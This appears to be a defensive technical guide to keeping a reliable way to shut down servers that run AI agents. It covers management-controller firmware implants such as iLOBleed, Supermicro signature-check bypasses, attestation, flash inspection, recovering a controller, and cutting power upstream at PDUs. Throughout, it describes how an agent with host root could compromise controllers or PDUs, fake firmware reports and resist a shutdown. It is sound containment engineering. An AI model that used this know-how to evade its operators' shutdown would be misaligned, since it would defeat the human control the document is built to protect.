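Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, described iLOBleed in December 2021 as the first malware found in iLO firmware outside a laboratory. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the company had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid in the controllers of Iranian organisations. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. How they first got in is also unknown, according to The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021).

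By the time Amnpardaz found the implant, the attackers had decided to wipe the server's disks, apparently to hide their tracks. They had set the implant to repeat the wipe at intervals, so the server would lose its data again if staff reinstalled it. The implant gave them full control of the server, but The Record describes no use of it other than wiping. Amnpardaz called the wiping a blatant mistake because it made discovery more likely. A quieter implant might have lasted longer, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that implants are rare.

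iLOBleed also blocked firmware upgrades. When an administrator tried to install a new version, the implant took the version number from the new firmware and displayed it in the web interface. It wrote the expected log entries and reported success, but installed nothing.

Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* shows an infected HPE controller that reported firmware version 2.55 but still had the login page from version 2.30. The old page revealed the implant because HPE had redesigned the page and the attackers hadn't copied the new design. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* notes that attackers could correct this in a later version.

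An implant can fake the firmware version a controller reports, its logs, and its message that an upgrade succeeded, so none of these proves that a suspect controller is clean. A list of installed versions is still useful for finding servers that need a patch, but it can't rule out an implant on a controller that an agent may have reached.

HPE (2022) said that the attackers had used CVE-2017-12542, which it had patched in 2017, and that only iLO 4 was affected. It told customers to install the patched firmware. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's forum, someone from Amnpardaz replied that this wasn't enough, because an implant already on the controller would fake the upgrade. They added that an attacker could also install an older, vulnerable version on a clean controller, add the implant and make the controller look up to date again.

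HPE's advice is reasonable if no attacker has reached the controller, but Amnpardaz's warning is the better guide once an agent has had root on the host. Operators should check the iLO 5 setting that blocks older firmware on every server, because the Amnpardaz employee said it was off by default.

Disconnecting the controller's network cable wouldn't have prevented an infection either, because someone with root on the host could install the implant from there.

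Amnpardaz published a free scanner for iLO firmware in January 2022, but Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* advises against using it. HPE gives owners no normal way to read the firmware, so the scanner copies it by exploiting old flaws, and doing so may violate the warranty. The scanner also relies on the controller it is checking to supply that copy. An implant designed to evade the scanner could return clean firmware, so a clean result from a suspect controller isn't conclusive.

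### Supermicro's signature checks

Signature checks on new firmware should keep implants out, but Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes over about a year to make its checks work.

Supermicro disclosed the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237, in January 2025 and credited Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA with finding it. The controller relied on a table inside the uploaded firmware file to decide which parts the signature covered. An attacker who changed the table could make a file containing malicious code pass the signature check.

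Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, then found a way around the fix, which became CVE-2025-7937. They also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in Supermicro products that use a different type of table. Supermicro fixed both, and Binarly bypassed both fixes. The results were CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, which Supermicro patched in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, gives the versions for the two boards Binarly tested:

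| Board | Flaw | Disclosed | Vulnerable version | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X12STW-F | CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | 01.05.15 | 01.06.17 (bypassed) |
| X12STW-F | CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | 01.06.17 | 01.07.09 (bypassed) |
| X12STW-F | CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | 01.07.09 | 01.08.08 |
| X13SEM-F | CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | 01.03.47 | 01.05.02 (bypassed) |
| X13SEM-F | CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | 01.05.02 | 01.06.10 |

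All five flaws are in the process that checks uploaded firmware. An attacker would normally need to log in to the controller as an administrator or trick an administrator into installing the malicious file. Root access on the host is enough by itself only if the board accepts updates from the host without a login, as one older Supermicro board did.

Because exploiting CVE-2025-6198 requires a login, its severity scores are well below those of flaws that don't. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) gives it 7.2 out of 10, and The Hacker News (2025) gives it 6.4. But an agent that had stolen an administrator's password could use the flaw to keep control of the controller after the operator changed the password.

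Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 patches and concluded that they fix the problem and also stop the controller from accepting older, vulnerable releases. He works for Binarly, which sells a product that looks for such flaws, but he also had the most experience of breaking the earlier fixes. He noted two remaining weaknesses:

- Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, so the old releases still have valid signatures. Only the other new checks keep them out.
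- On the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the controller's main operating system. The earlier checks ran in a more protected environment. Someone with root on the controller might be able to skip the new one.

Operators should install the January 2026 firmware or a later release. Supermicro lists more than 100 affected boards and warns that some need an intermediate version first. The company said it knew of no malicious use of the two latest flaws.

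Signed updates help keep implants off a clean controller, but they can't be relied on to remove an implant that is already there. The existing firmware receives the new file, checks it and writes it to the flash chip, and an implant in that firmware can fake all three steps.

### Checking firmware before it runs

A hardware root of trust checks the firmware each time the controller starts. The first code to run is in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. It checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after it, until the controller's operating system has loaded. If a check fails, the controller should either stop or restore a clean copy.

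Some servers have the root of trust inside the controller's own chip. HPE introduced this with iLO 5, and Dell with iDRAC9. Supermicro offers it on boards with suitable hardware, such as ASPEED's AST2600, and Ivanov recommends turning it on. Other servers use a separate chip that checks the flash before letting the controller start. NVIDIA's DGX H100 has such a chip, as do AWS servers with the Nitro security chip. A separate chip is the stronger design because an implant in the controller has no direct control over it.

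A root of trust can still miss an implant:

**Flaws in the check.** On the X13SEM-F, Binarly's altered operating system ran whether or not the root of trust was on. HPE's startup checks had a critical flaw too. Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny (2021) recall in *HPE iLO 5 security* that they found it in earlier work and that it let them load altered software.

After startup, the root of trust doesn't check the firmware again until the controller restarts, which may not happen for months. Removing mains power clears any change in the controller's memory, but not an implant in the flash.

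Moore's CVE-2026-65221 lets someone who can restore a saved configuration include code in it that runs as root when the controller starts. The firmware doesn't change, so a check that covers only the firmware would miss it. Moore demonstrated this on about four generations of one vendor's controllers.

In 2018, the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-193, a broader set of requirements for firmware throughout a computer, including management controllers. It covers important settings as well as code, and requires protection against unauthorised changes, detection of changes that happen anyway, and recovery to a clean state.

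Many manufacturers say their servers follow SP 800-193. An operator should ask whether that claim covers the controller as well as the host's boot firmware, and what starts a recovery. Supermicro's flaws were failures of protection, and a server with good detection and recovery might have caught the altered firmware at the next restart.

Automatic recovery has drawbacks for an off-switch. An agent that could trigger recovery repeatedly could keep the controller unavailable, just as it could by causing repeated updates or crashes. The backup firmware may also be an old version with a known flaw. Operators should update the backup whenever they update the main firmware and set an alert for every recovery.

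### Signed measurements

A root of trust normally makes its decision inside the server, and the operator sees only whether the controller started. Attestation gives the operator evidence to check independently. The usual standard is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by DMTF. A check works as follows:

1. The operator's computer asks the device for a certificate that identifies it and leads back to its manufacturer.
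2. The computer sends a random number and asks for measurements, which are hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the device's firmware and settings.
3. The device returns the measurements with a signature that also covers the random number. It makes the signature with a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. The computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of known good values.

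The random number prevents an implant from replaying an answer the device gave when it was clean. To fake a correct answer, the implant would need the private key or control of the hardware that takes the measurements. The operator therefore has to know which part of the server takes them. If the controller's main firmware measures itself, an implant can measure a clean copy and sign the result. The measurements are much better evidence if they come from a separate chip or from code that runs before the firmware loads.

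A product sheet may list SPDM support even though the operator can't use SPDM to check the controller. On HPE servers with iLO 6, for example, the controller uses SPDM to check devices such as network cards. This helps detect altered firmware on a card but doesn't show whether iLO's own firmware has been altered.

Redfish has a standard request for signed measurements that lets the operator supply a random number. If a separate chip signs the answer, the suspect controller can safely relay it, because any change would invalidate the signature. The controller can still block the answer, so the operator should treat a missing answer as a failed check. Before buying servers, operators should ask for a demonstration in which they send their own random number and receive signed measurements of the controller's firmware.

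A compromised or vulnerable controller can still give a valid answer. Like a root of trust, the check may miss changes in memory after startup. Genuine firmware with a serious flaw also produces correct measurements. If the manufacturer doesn't publish the correct measurements, the operator has to record them from a new server and assume that it arrived clean.

### Reading the flash chip from outside

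An operator can read the controller's flash chip without relying on the controller itself. A technician unplugs the server, connects a flash programmer to the chip and copies the contents to a clean computer. The controller's software isn't running, so an implant can't alter the copy to hide itself.

Deciding what the copy should contain is harder, because the flash also holds settings, accounts and logs that differ between healthy servers. Investigators compare the parts that should be identical, such as the startup code and operating system, with a known good image of the same version. They have to examine the changeable parts separately, because an attacker can use a flaw like CVE-2026-65221 to hide code there.

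Encryption can make a reference copy hard to obtain. Gazet and his colleagues noticed in early 2020 that HPE had started to distribute encrypted iLO 5 firmware, so an owner can't directly compare the downloaded file with the chip's contents. The best reference is a copy the operator made before any agent ran on the server. If there isn't one, a copy from a new server of the same model with the same firmware version may work.

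Some boards have a second flash chip with a backup copy of the firmware, and some controllers also store data in other memory. The technician needs the manufacturer's help or a good diagram to find all of this storage. On some boards the chip is soldered and hard to reach, so a careless attempt to access it could damage it.

This method is slow. If each server takes half an hour, checking 200 would take one technician 100 hours. Reading a random sample is a good way to look for a widespread implant, but it can't clear the servers nobody examined. Attestation is more practical for routine checks. Technicians can then directly read the controllers that fail and a few that pass.

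### Recovering a controller after an agent has had host root

The operator first has to decide how much of this work a particular server needs. Replacing every board after every incident would be wasteful, but a clean list of accounts isn't enough evidence to skip the work. What matters most is whether the agent had a way to reach the controller:

| What the operator knows | What to do with the controller |
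|---|---|
| The agent never left its virtual machine and had no network route to the controller | Check the accounts and logs, then keep using it |
| The agent had host root, but earlier tests showed that every channel from the host was closed | Check the settings and obtain signed measurements or read the flash |
| The agent had host root, and a channel was open or nobody had tested it | Rewrite the flash or replace the board |
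| The flash contains unexplained code, or the controller gave a false report | Replace the board, keep the old one as evidence and examine other controllers it could reach |

The second case applies only if the tests covered the firmware update route and any hardware bridges as well as KCS. Otherwise, the third case applies.

Staff should unplug every power cable from a server with a suspect controller, so that an implant can't turn the host back on or wipe its disks. If the server shares power with others in a chassis, staff may have to remove it from the chassis. They should also disconnect the management cable, so the controller can't contact other controllers if someone restores power by mistake.

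Removing power erases the controller's RAM, which may contain evidence. Losing that evidence is usually acceptable, because a copy made through a suspect controller isn't reliable and delay gives an implant more time to act. An investigator with special equipment might choose to preserve the memory, but only after the host has lost power and the network ports are blocked.

**Preserving the evidence.** Before anyone restarts the server or its controller, a technician should copy all of the controller's flash chips, because restarting the controller could overwrite old log entries or let an implant delete itself. The technician should also record each copy's hash so that investigators can later show that nobody has changed it, and copy the host's disks on a separate machine.

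The most useful logs are probably outside the controller. Jump hosts record who logged in, switches record connections, and rack equipment records power use. Controller logs that operators had already sent to another machine are also worth keeping, because they can show when the controller restarted or received new firmware.

Staff should write a clean firmware image directly to the flash chip with a hardware programmer, because an implant could fake an installation done through the controller's web page, through Redfish or from the host. The reinstallation routine that IBM adopted for its rented servers has the same weakness if the controller itself carries it out.

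The firmware image should come from the manufacturer, and staff should check its hash on a computer that the agent could not reach. They should also rewrite the backup copy and the stored settings. Some of the stored data, such as the server's serial number and network addresses, is unique to the board. The manufacturer may have to supply a tool or do the work, and operators should find this out before an incident.

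Replacing the board is simpler if the manufacturer can't provide a suitable image. On an expensive AI server, a new board may also cost less than the downtime. Some newer servers put the controller on a removable card, which makes replacement easier. Staff should keep the old part out of the spares and warn anyone who receives it for repair. The new part needs the same firmware updates and settings as a new server.

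Cleaning the controller alone may not be enough. An agent with root access on the host may also have altered the host's boot firmware or the firmware on a network card or GPU. Eclypsium points out that iLO can update the host's boot firmware, so an implant in the controller could install another there. Staff should restore or replace all of these parts before starting the server, since any of them might reinfect the controller.

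**Changing credentials.** If any of the controller's passwords also work on other systems, the operator should immediately change them there. The operator should also immediately change the credentials for the controller's accounts on services such as the staff directory and monitoring. The controller's own password should be changed only after the firmware is clean, because an implant could read the new one.

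The operator also needs to replace the controller's certificate and private key, and any passwords that staff typed through its remote console. The operator should then record the new certificate for the emergency script. Every secret the agent could read on the host, including access tokens and encryption keys, needs to be changed too.

Staff should re-enter the controller's settings from a written list or a trusted script. Restoring a saved configuration file is quicker, but it might bring back an account that the agent created or, if the controller has a flaw like CVE-2026-65221, the implant itself.

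**Returning to service.** The operator can now make a new reference copy of the flash and repeat the tests of every channel from the host. The last check is a forced power-off, confirmed by a power reading that doesn't come from the controller. One successful power-off can't rule out an implant that behaves normally during tests, so the decision to return the machine to service should rest mainly on how staff cleaned the firmware.

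If staff can't rewrite the firmware or replace the board, the server should not run agents again. It may still be useful for isolated work with no sensitive data if staff disconnect its management port and block its controller from using the host's network port. Otherwise, the operator should retire it.

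## A second way to cut power

If the operator can't reach or trust the controller, they can stop the host by cutting power upstream of the server. This also stops the controller, along with any implant in it, until somebody restores the power.

Lenovo's *Remove a power shelf from the rack* warns that neither the power button on the equipment nor the switch on a power supply removes the electrical current, and tells technicians to disconnect every cord.

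### Where to cut the power

A switched power distribution unit (PDU) is a rack power strip with outlets that staff can turn on and off over a network. The APC models that Schneider Electric (2021) describes can also monitor each outlet and switch outlets in sequence. Redfish also covers some PDUs, and DMTF defines three power settings for an outlet: On, Off and PowerCycle. As with the controller, PowerCycle is the wrong choice for an agent's host.

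Some PDUs only measure power, and even a switched PDU may reject a command. Server Technology's *Xerus™ JSON-RPC API*, a programming guide for one family of PDUs, includes separate errors for an outlet that can't switch, an outlet that is disabled and a PDU with relay control turned off (the relay makes or breaks the circuit). The PDU also counts relay failures. Operators should check for these conditions before they need to cut the power.

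In many large AI systems, power shelves convert the incoming supply to direct current and feed it to a busbar, a metal conductor shared by the whole rack, so there isn't an outlet for each server. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows a rack with 18 compute trays, nine network switch trays and six or eight power shelves. Turning off one shelf won't stop an agent, because the others keep the busbar live. According to NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement*, the power supplies in its DGX GB200 rack are redundant enough that staff can replace one while at least four shelves are healthy. To be sure of stopping the host, the operator has to turn off every shelf, which also cuts power to every other tray in the rack.

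A technician may be able to disconnect a single tray by sliding it off the busbar. The operator should ask the manufacturer beforehand whether this is safe while the tray is running.

Breakers and cables don't depend on a PDU's software, but somebody usually has to be in the building to use them. For its Cray supercomputer cabinets, HPE tells staff to turn off the breakers for each shelf and says the system takes about 30 seconds to lose its remaining power. Pulling an ordinary server's cord takes a moment, but Lenovo warns that disconnecting the heavy power cable on one of its racks may take two people.

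| Method | Speed | What loses power | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched PDU outlets | Seconds after login | One server, or every server in a shared chassis | Yes |
| Power shelves | Usually seconds after the last shelf turns off | The whole rack | Yes, if the shelves support it |
| Breakers | The time to reach the panel, plus up to half a minute | A shelf, a rack or several racks | Usually no |
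| Pulling cables | Minutes if staff are on site, possibly hours if not | One server or a whole rack | No |

Switched outlets are the best second method for an ordinary server because they are fast and needn't affect neighbouring servers. Pulling the cables is the best last resort because an agent can't block it through software.

### Why a power cut can miss the host

Most servers in data centres have at least two power supplies, often connected to different PDUs so that the server survives losing one. The operator must therefore turn off both outlets and leave them off. In *Problem with dual-PDU fencing node with redundant PSUs*, Digimer (2013) told a cluster mailing list about software that restarted the two outlets one after the other. The first supply regained power before the second lost it, so the server never stopped. Red Hat's *Configuring fencing for redundant power supplies* now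 tells administrators to mark both devices as required, so that both supplies are off before either comes back on.

One PDU may also fail to respond. Kelly (2016), in *failed 'reboot' action with paired switched PDUs leaves no power*, describes a test in which one of a server's two PDUs was unplugged. The cluster software turned off the outlet on the working PDU, couldn't reach the other and reported a failure. The server then had no power, which would be a safe result for an agent's host. A PDU that lost its network connection while its outlets stayed live would be worse, because the host would keep running on that feed. The operator should treat a missing reply as a failed cut and send somebody to the rack.

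If someone has moved a server without updating the outlet map, the operator may turn off someone else's machine and leave the agent running. The PDU will still report success. In the discussion of Kelly's report, the engineer Marek Grac pointed out that the software checks only the outlet, so it wouldn't detect that nothing was plugged in.

To check the map without interrupting the host, staff can run a heavy job on it and see which outlets' power readings rise. A drill that turns off both outlets during maintenance is a stronger test. Staff should repeat the drill whenever someone moves a server or replaces a PDU.

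**Shared equipment.** Several servers in one chassis may share power supplies, so cutting the power stops them all. Turning off one cabinet may also leave some of its equipment running, because that equipment may draw power from another cabinet. HPE notes that the cooling unit in one type of cabinet can stay on after staff turn off that cabinet's breakers. It is simplest to run agents on servers with their own power supplies, or to fill a shared chassis with hosts that the operator is willing to shut down together.

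**Batteries.** An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps equipment running when the mains fails. If the operator opens a breaker upstream of a UPS, the agent may keep running for many minutes. PDU outlets are usually downstream of the UPS, so turning them off cuts power immediately. Some racks also have batteries connected to the busbar, which staff have to turn off separately.

The energy stored inside newer power supplies matters much less. NVIDIA describes supplies for its GB300 systems that store 65 joules per GPU, enough to run a GPU drawing one kilowatt for 65 milliseconds.

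### A PDU is a networked computer too

A switched PDU has its own firmware, accounts and usually a web page, and it can have the same kinds of flaws as a baseboard management controller. An agent that took over a PDU could refuse the operator's command, turn the outlet back on or falsify the power reading that the operator uses to check the controller. Moore scanned the public internet and got answers from 875 PDUs. That is few compared with the number of exposed controllers, but an agent inside a company's network may be able to reach PDUs that can't be reached from the internet.

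In July 2026, Eaton disclosed three flaws in the firmware of its Tripp Lite LX power equipment and said it would not fix them. ivision's *Three Steps To Unauthenticated Root on Eaton / Tripp Lite PowerAlert Device Manager* (2026) explains that the three together let anyone who can reach the device gain root without a password. The first flaw alone gives administrator access, including power control. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22620* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores that flaw 8.6 out of 10.

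ivision tested version 15.5.7 on one PDU model but expects the flaws to affect other products with the same firmware, including battery units. It recommends restricting access to a few trusted machines and disabling the web and SSH interfaces where nobody needs them. Both are on by default. But an operator who disables them may lose the ability to turn off outlets remotely, so a PDU that serves as part of an off-switch needs replacing. Eaton had ended support for the firmware on 31 March, and NVD's *CVE-2026-22621 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, labels the second flaw "Unsupported When Assigned". Buyers should ask how long a PDU will receive updates, since it may stay in a rack longer than the servers do.

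PDUs from two different brands may still fail together. Raritan's *SCP Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) warns that any user who could log in to its PDUs, whatever their permissions, could overwrite files. Server Technology's *SCP Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), published the same day, describes the same flaw. Legrand owns both brands, and their PDUs use related firmware called Xerus. On an affected PDU, an agent that stole a read-only monitoring password might be able to replace a configuration file.

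Shared firmware can also cause failures without an attacker. According to Raritan's *Flash Write Cycle Issue* (2026), Xerus versions 4.0.0 to 4.3.12 wrote energy readings to flash memory too often, which could wear it out. The outlets would stay in their current state, so a PDU with worn-out flash might keep powering the host but stop responding reliably to commands. Version 4.3.14 fixes both problems.

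CISA's *Dataprobe iBoot-PDU (Update A)* (2022) lists twelve flaws in another manufacturer's PDUs. Two have severity scores of 9.8, and the advisory warns that an attacker could run code on the device without logging in. Another flaw involving a cloud service for managing PDUs remotely could expose information about other customers' devices. Dataprobe released a fix, but NVD's *CVE-2023-3259 Detail* describes a later login bypass that also affected newer firmware. An agent's host should not depend on a PDU that accepts commands through a cloud service.

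### Keeping the PDU separate from the controller

A PDU is a useful backup only if the agent can't defeat it the same way it defeats the controller. In 2014, Raritan's PX power equipment had cipher suite 0, an IPMI flaw already known from server controllers. *Raritian PX power distribution software is vulnerable to the cipher zero attack* (King, 2014) warns that an attacker could log in with any password. An agent that found both devices on one network could have used the same method on each.

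Newer power equipment also has much in common with server controllers. Flex makes a 110 kW power shelf for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks that has its own Ethernet port, a Redfish service and, like many server controllers, an ASPEED chip. The operator should check security advisories for the power shelf as well as the server, although these similarities don't mean that the shelf and the controller share a flaw.

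Management software can also put the controller and its backup under one login. DMTF's *DSP2056 1.1.0* presents managing servers and power equipment together with common tools as an advantage of Redfish. NVIDIA plans a rack management service that will control compute trays, switches and power shelves. Such tools save staff time, but an agent that compromised one could control both ways of cutting power.

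For an agent's host, the PDU should have:

- a separate network, with its own switch where possible, that controllers can't reach
- a different password from the controller's, stored somewhere else
- a local emergency account that doesn't depend on the staff directory
- a separate jump host, so that one stolen session can't reach both devices.

The PDU's password needs the same protection as the controller's shutdown credential. If the operator can't afford a second network, strict firewall rules and separate passwords remove the easiest ways for an agent to defeat both the controller and the PDU.

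### How often both methods would fail

How much a PDU helps depends heavily on how many causes of failure it shares with the controller. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails in 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of attempts.

Now suppose that a tenth of each device's failures have a shared cause, such as a broken management switch or an outdated record of where the host is. If *p* is the failure rate of each device and *s* is the share of failures with a common cause, then approximately:

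*both fail* = *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 1% and *s* = 10%, the result is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both devices fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 5% | About 0.06% |
| 10% | About 0.11% |
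| 50% | About 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

Buying a more reliable PDU would hardly help in the 10% case. Even if the operator eliminated every separate failure, shared failures would still stop both methods in 0.1% of attempts. Halving the shared failures would nearly halve the rate at which both methods fail.

In these figures, cutting the power at the PDU counts as one action. If a server has two PDUs, and each independently fails to cut the power 1% of the time, at least one will fail in about 2% of attempts. The operator should therefore measure how often all of the server's PDUs cut the power in the same attempt.

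### Why there is no single failure rate

The calculation above assumes that the agent isn't interfering. If the agent already controls the management controller, the operator should assume that the forced power-off will fail. The chance that both methods fail is then the PDU's 1%, about nine times the 0.11% from the example with shared causes.

| Agent's access | Controller fails | PDU cut fails | Both fail |
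|---|---|---|---|
| Level (a): no host root and no route to either device | 1% | 1% | About 0.11% |
| Level (b): host root, with every channel closed and tested | 1% | 1% | About 0.11% |
| Level (b): host root, with a channel open | Anywhere from 1% to 100% | 1% | Up to about 1% |
| Level (c): control of the controller, with a separate PDU | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Level (c): control of the controller, and the PDU has the same password | 100% | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

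Averaging these rows into one figure would be misleading. Suppose the agent is at level (a) in 99 of 100 incidents and at level (c) in the other. With a separate PDU, the average chance that both methods fail is about 0.12%, but it is 1% in the one incident where the agent controls the controller. If the PDU shares the controller's password, the average rises to about 1.1%, almost all of it from that one incident.

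The average also depends on how often agents reach level (c), which nobody has measured and drills can't show. The operator should estimate a separate failure rate for each level of access and, during an incident, use the rate for the worst level that fits the evidence.

### An escalation order

The operator needs to decide in advance how long to wait before trying the next method. Otherwise, staff may spend ten minutes fixing a login while the agent keeps running. The following time limits are a starting point for a host with its own power supplies and staff on site. Drills should show whether the limits are realistic.

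| Step | Time limit from the first command | Who may authorise it | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forced power-off through the controller | Send immediately | Any operator on call, alone | Always go on to the independent check |
| 2. Independent check of the power draw | 60 seconds | No approval needed | The reading is missing or above the host's recorded "off" level |
| 3. Cut every outlet that feeds the host | 2 minutes | The same operator, or the incident lead if others share the supply | An outlet doesn't respond, or still shows any load |
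| 4. Disconnect the cables or open the breaker | 15 minutes | The operator for one host's cables; the facilities lead for a breaker that feeds others | Continue until the server is completely dark |

After the operator switches off the outlet, the power reading should be zero, not the standby level that follows a forced power-off. If the PDU may be compromised, the operator needs a reading from an upstream meter or someone at the rack to check the server. A server without power should have no lights on, no fans running, and no link on its management port.

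A technician should set off for the rack when the operator sends the first command, not after the outlet cut fails. If the forced power-off works, the only loss is the time spent walking. At an unstaffed remote site, physically disconnecting the host may take hours, so there is good reason to have a second, separately controlled device upstream of the PDU.

Some evidence justifies skipping steps. If the controller has given a false report or the agent has its password, the operator should immediately cut power at the outlets. If the agent has host root and a channel to the controller may be open, the operator should send the forced power-off and cut power at the outlets at the same time. If there is a sign that the agent has reached the PDU, the operator can immediately unplug the power cables.

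Deciding who can authorize a power cut is hardest when it would also stop other people's machines. The operator and the owners of those machines should agree beforehand on what evidence justifies a cut, such as confirmation that the agent has root on the host and a failed attempt to power the host off. If that evidence exists and the incident lead doesn't answer within two minutes, the on-call operator should be allowed to cut power, so that one missed call doesn't keep the agent running.

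Physical switches need similar rules. Aerospace Corporation's *PE-10* reproduces a US government security control that requires organisations to put emergency power switches where authorised staff can reach them and to protect the switches from unauthorised use. A cover and an alarm can meet both requirements without slowing anyone down. Only trained staff should handle power shelves or breakers. A switch that cuts power to the whole room should be the last choice, because it may also stop the cooling and the network equipment that staff need to contain the incident.

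Once the host is off, staff should leave its cables unplugged and label them. If the cables stay connected, someone with the PDU's password could turn the outlets back on, and the host might then start again, depending on the server's restart settings. The PDU's own restart settings may also turn the outlets on after a power failure.

### When to isolate the network at the same time

Cutting the power can take several minutes if the first method fails, and the agent may still be online during that time. If the agent may have root access to the host, a second person should therefore block the host's data ports while the operator sends the forced power-off, without either waiting for the other to finish.

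Network isolation matters most when the power cut needs approval. Blocking one host's ports leaves the rest of the chassis running, and staff can easily reverse it after a false alarm, so the operator on call should be able to order it without approval. Isolation also reduces the harm the agent can do while a technician travels to a remote site.

An operator working alone should force the power off first, because that takes one command and stops everything on the host. If the independent check fails or the outlet cut needs approval, the operator should block the ports next. The block must not cut the operator's route to the controller or the PDU, so a port shared by the host and its controller may have to stay open until the host is off or the operator has given up on the controller.
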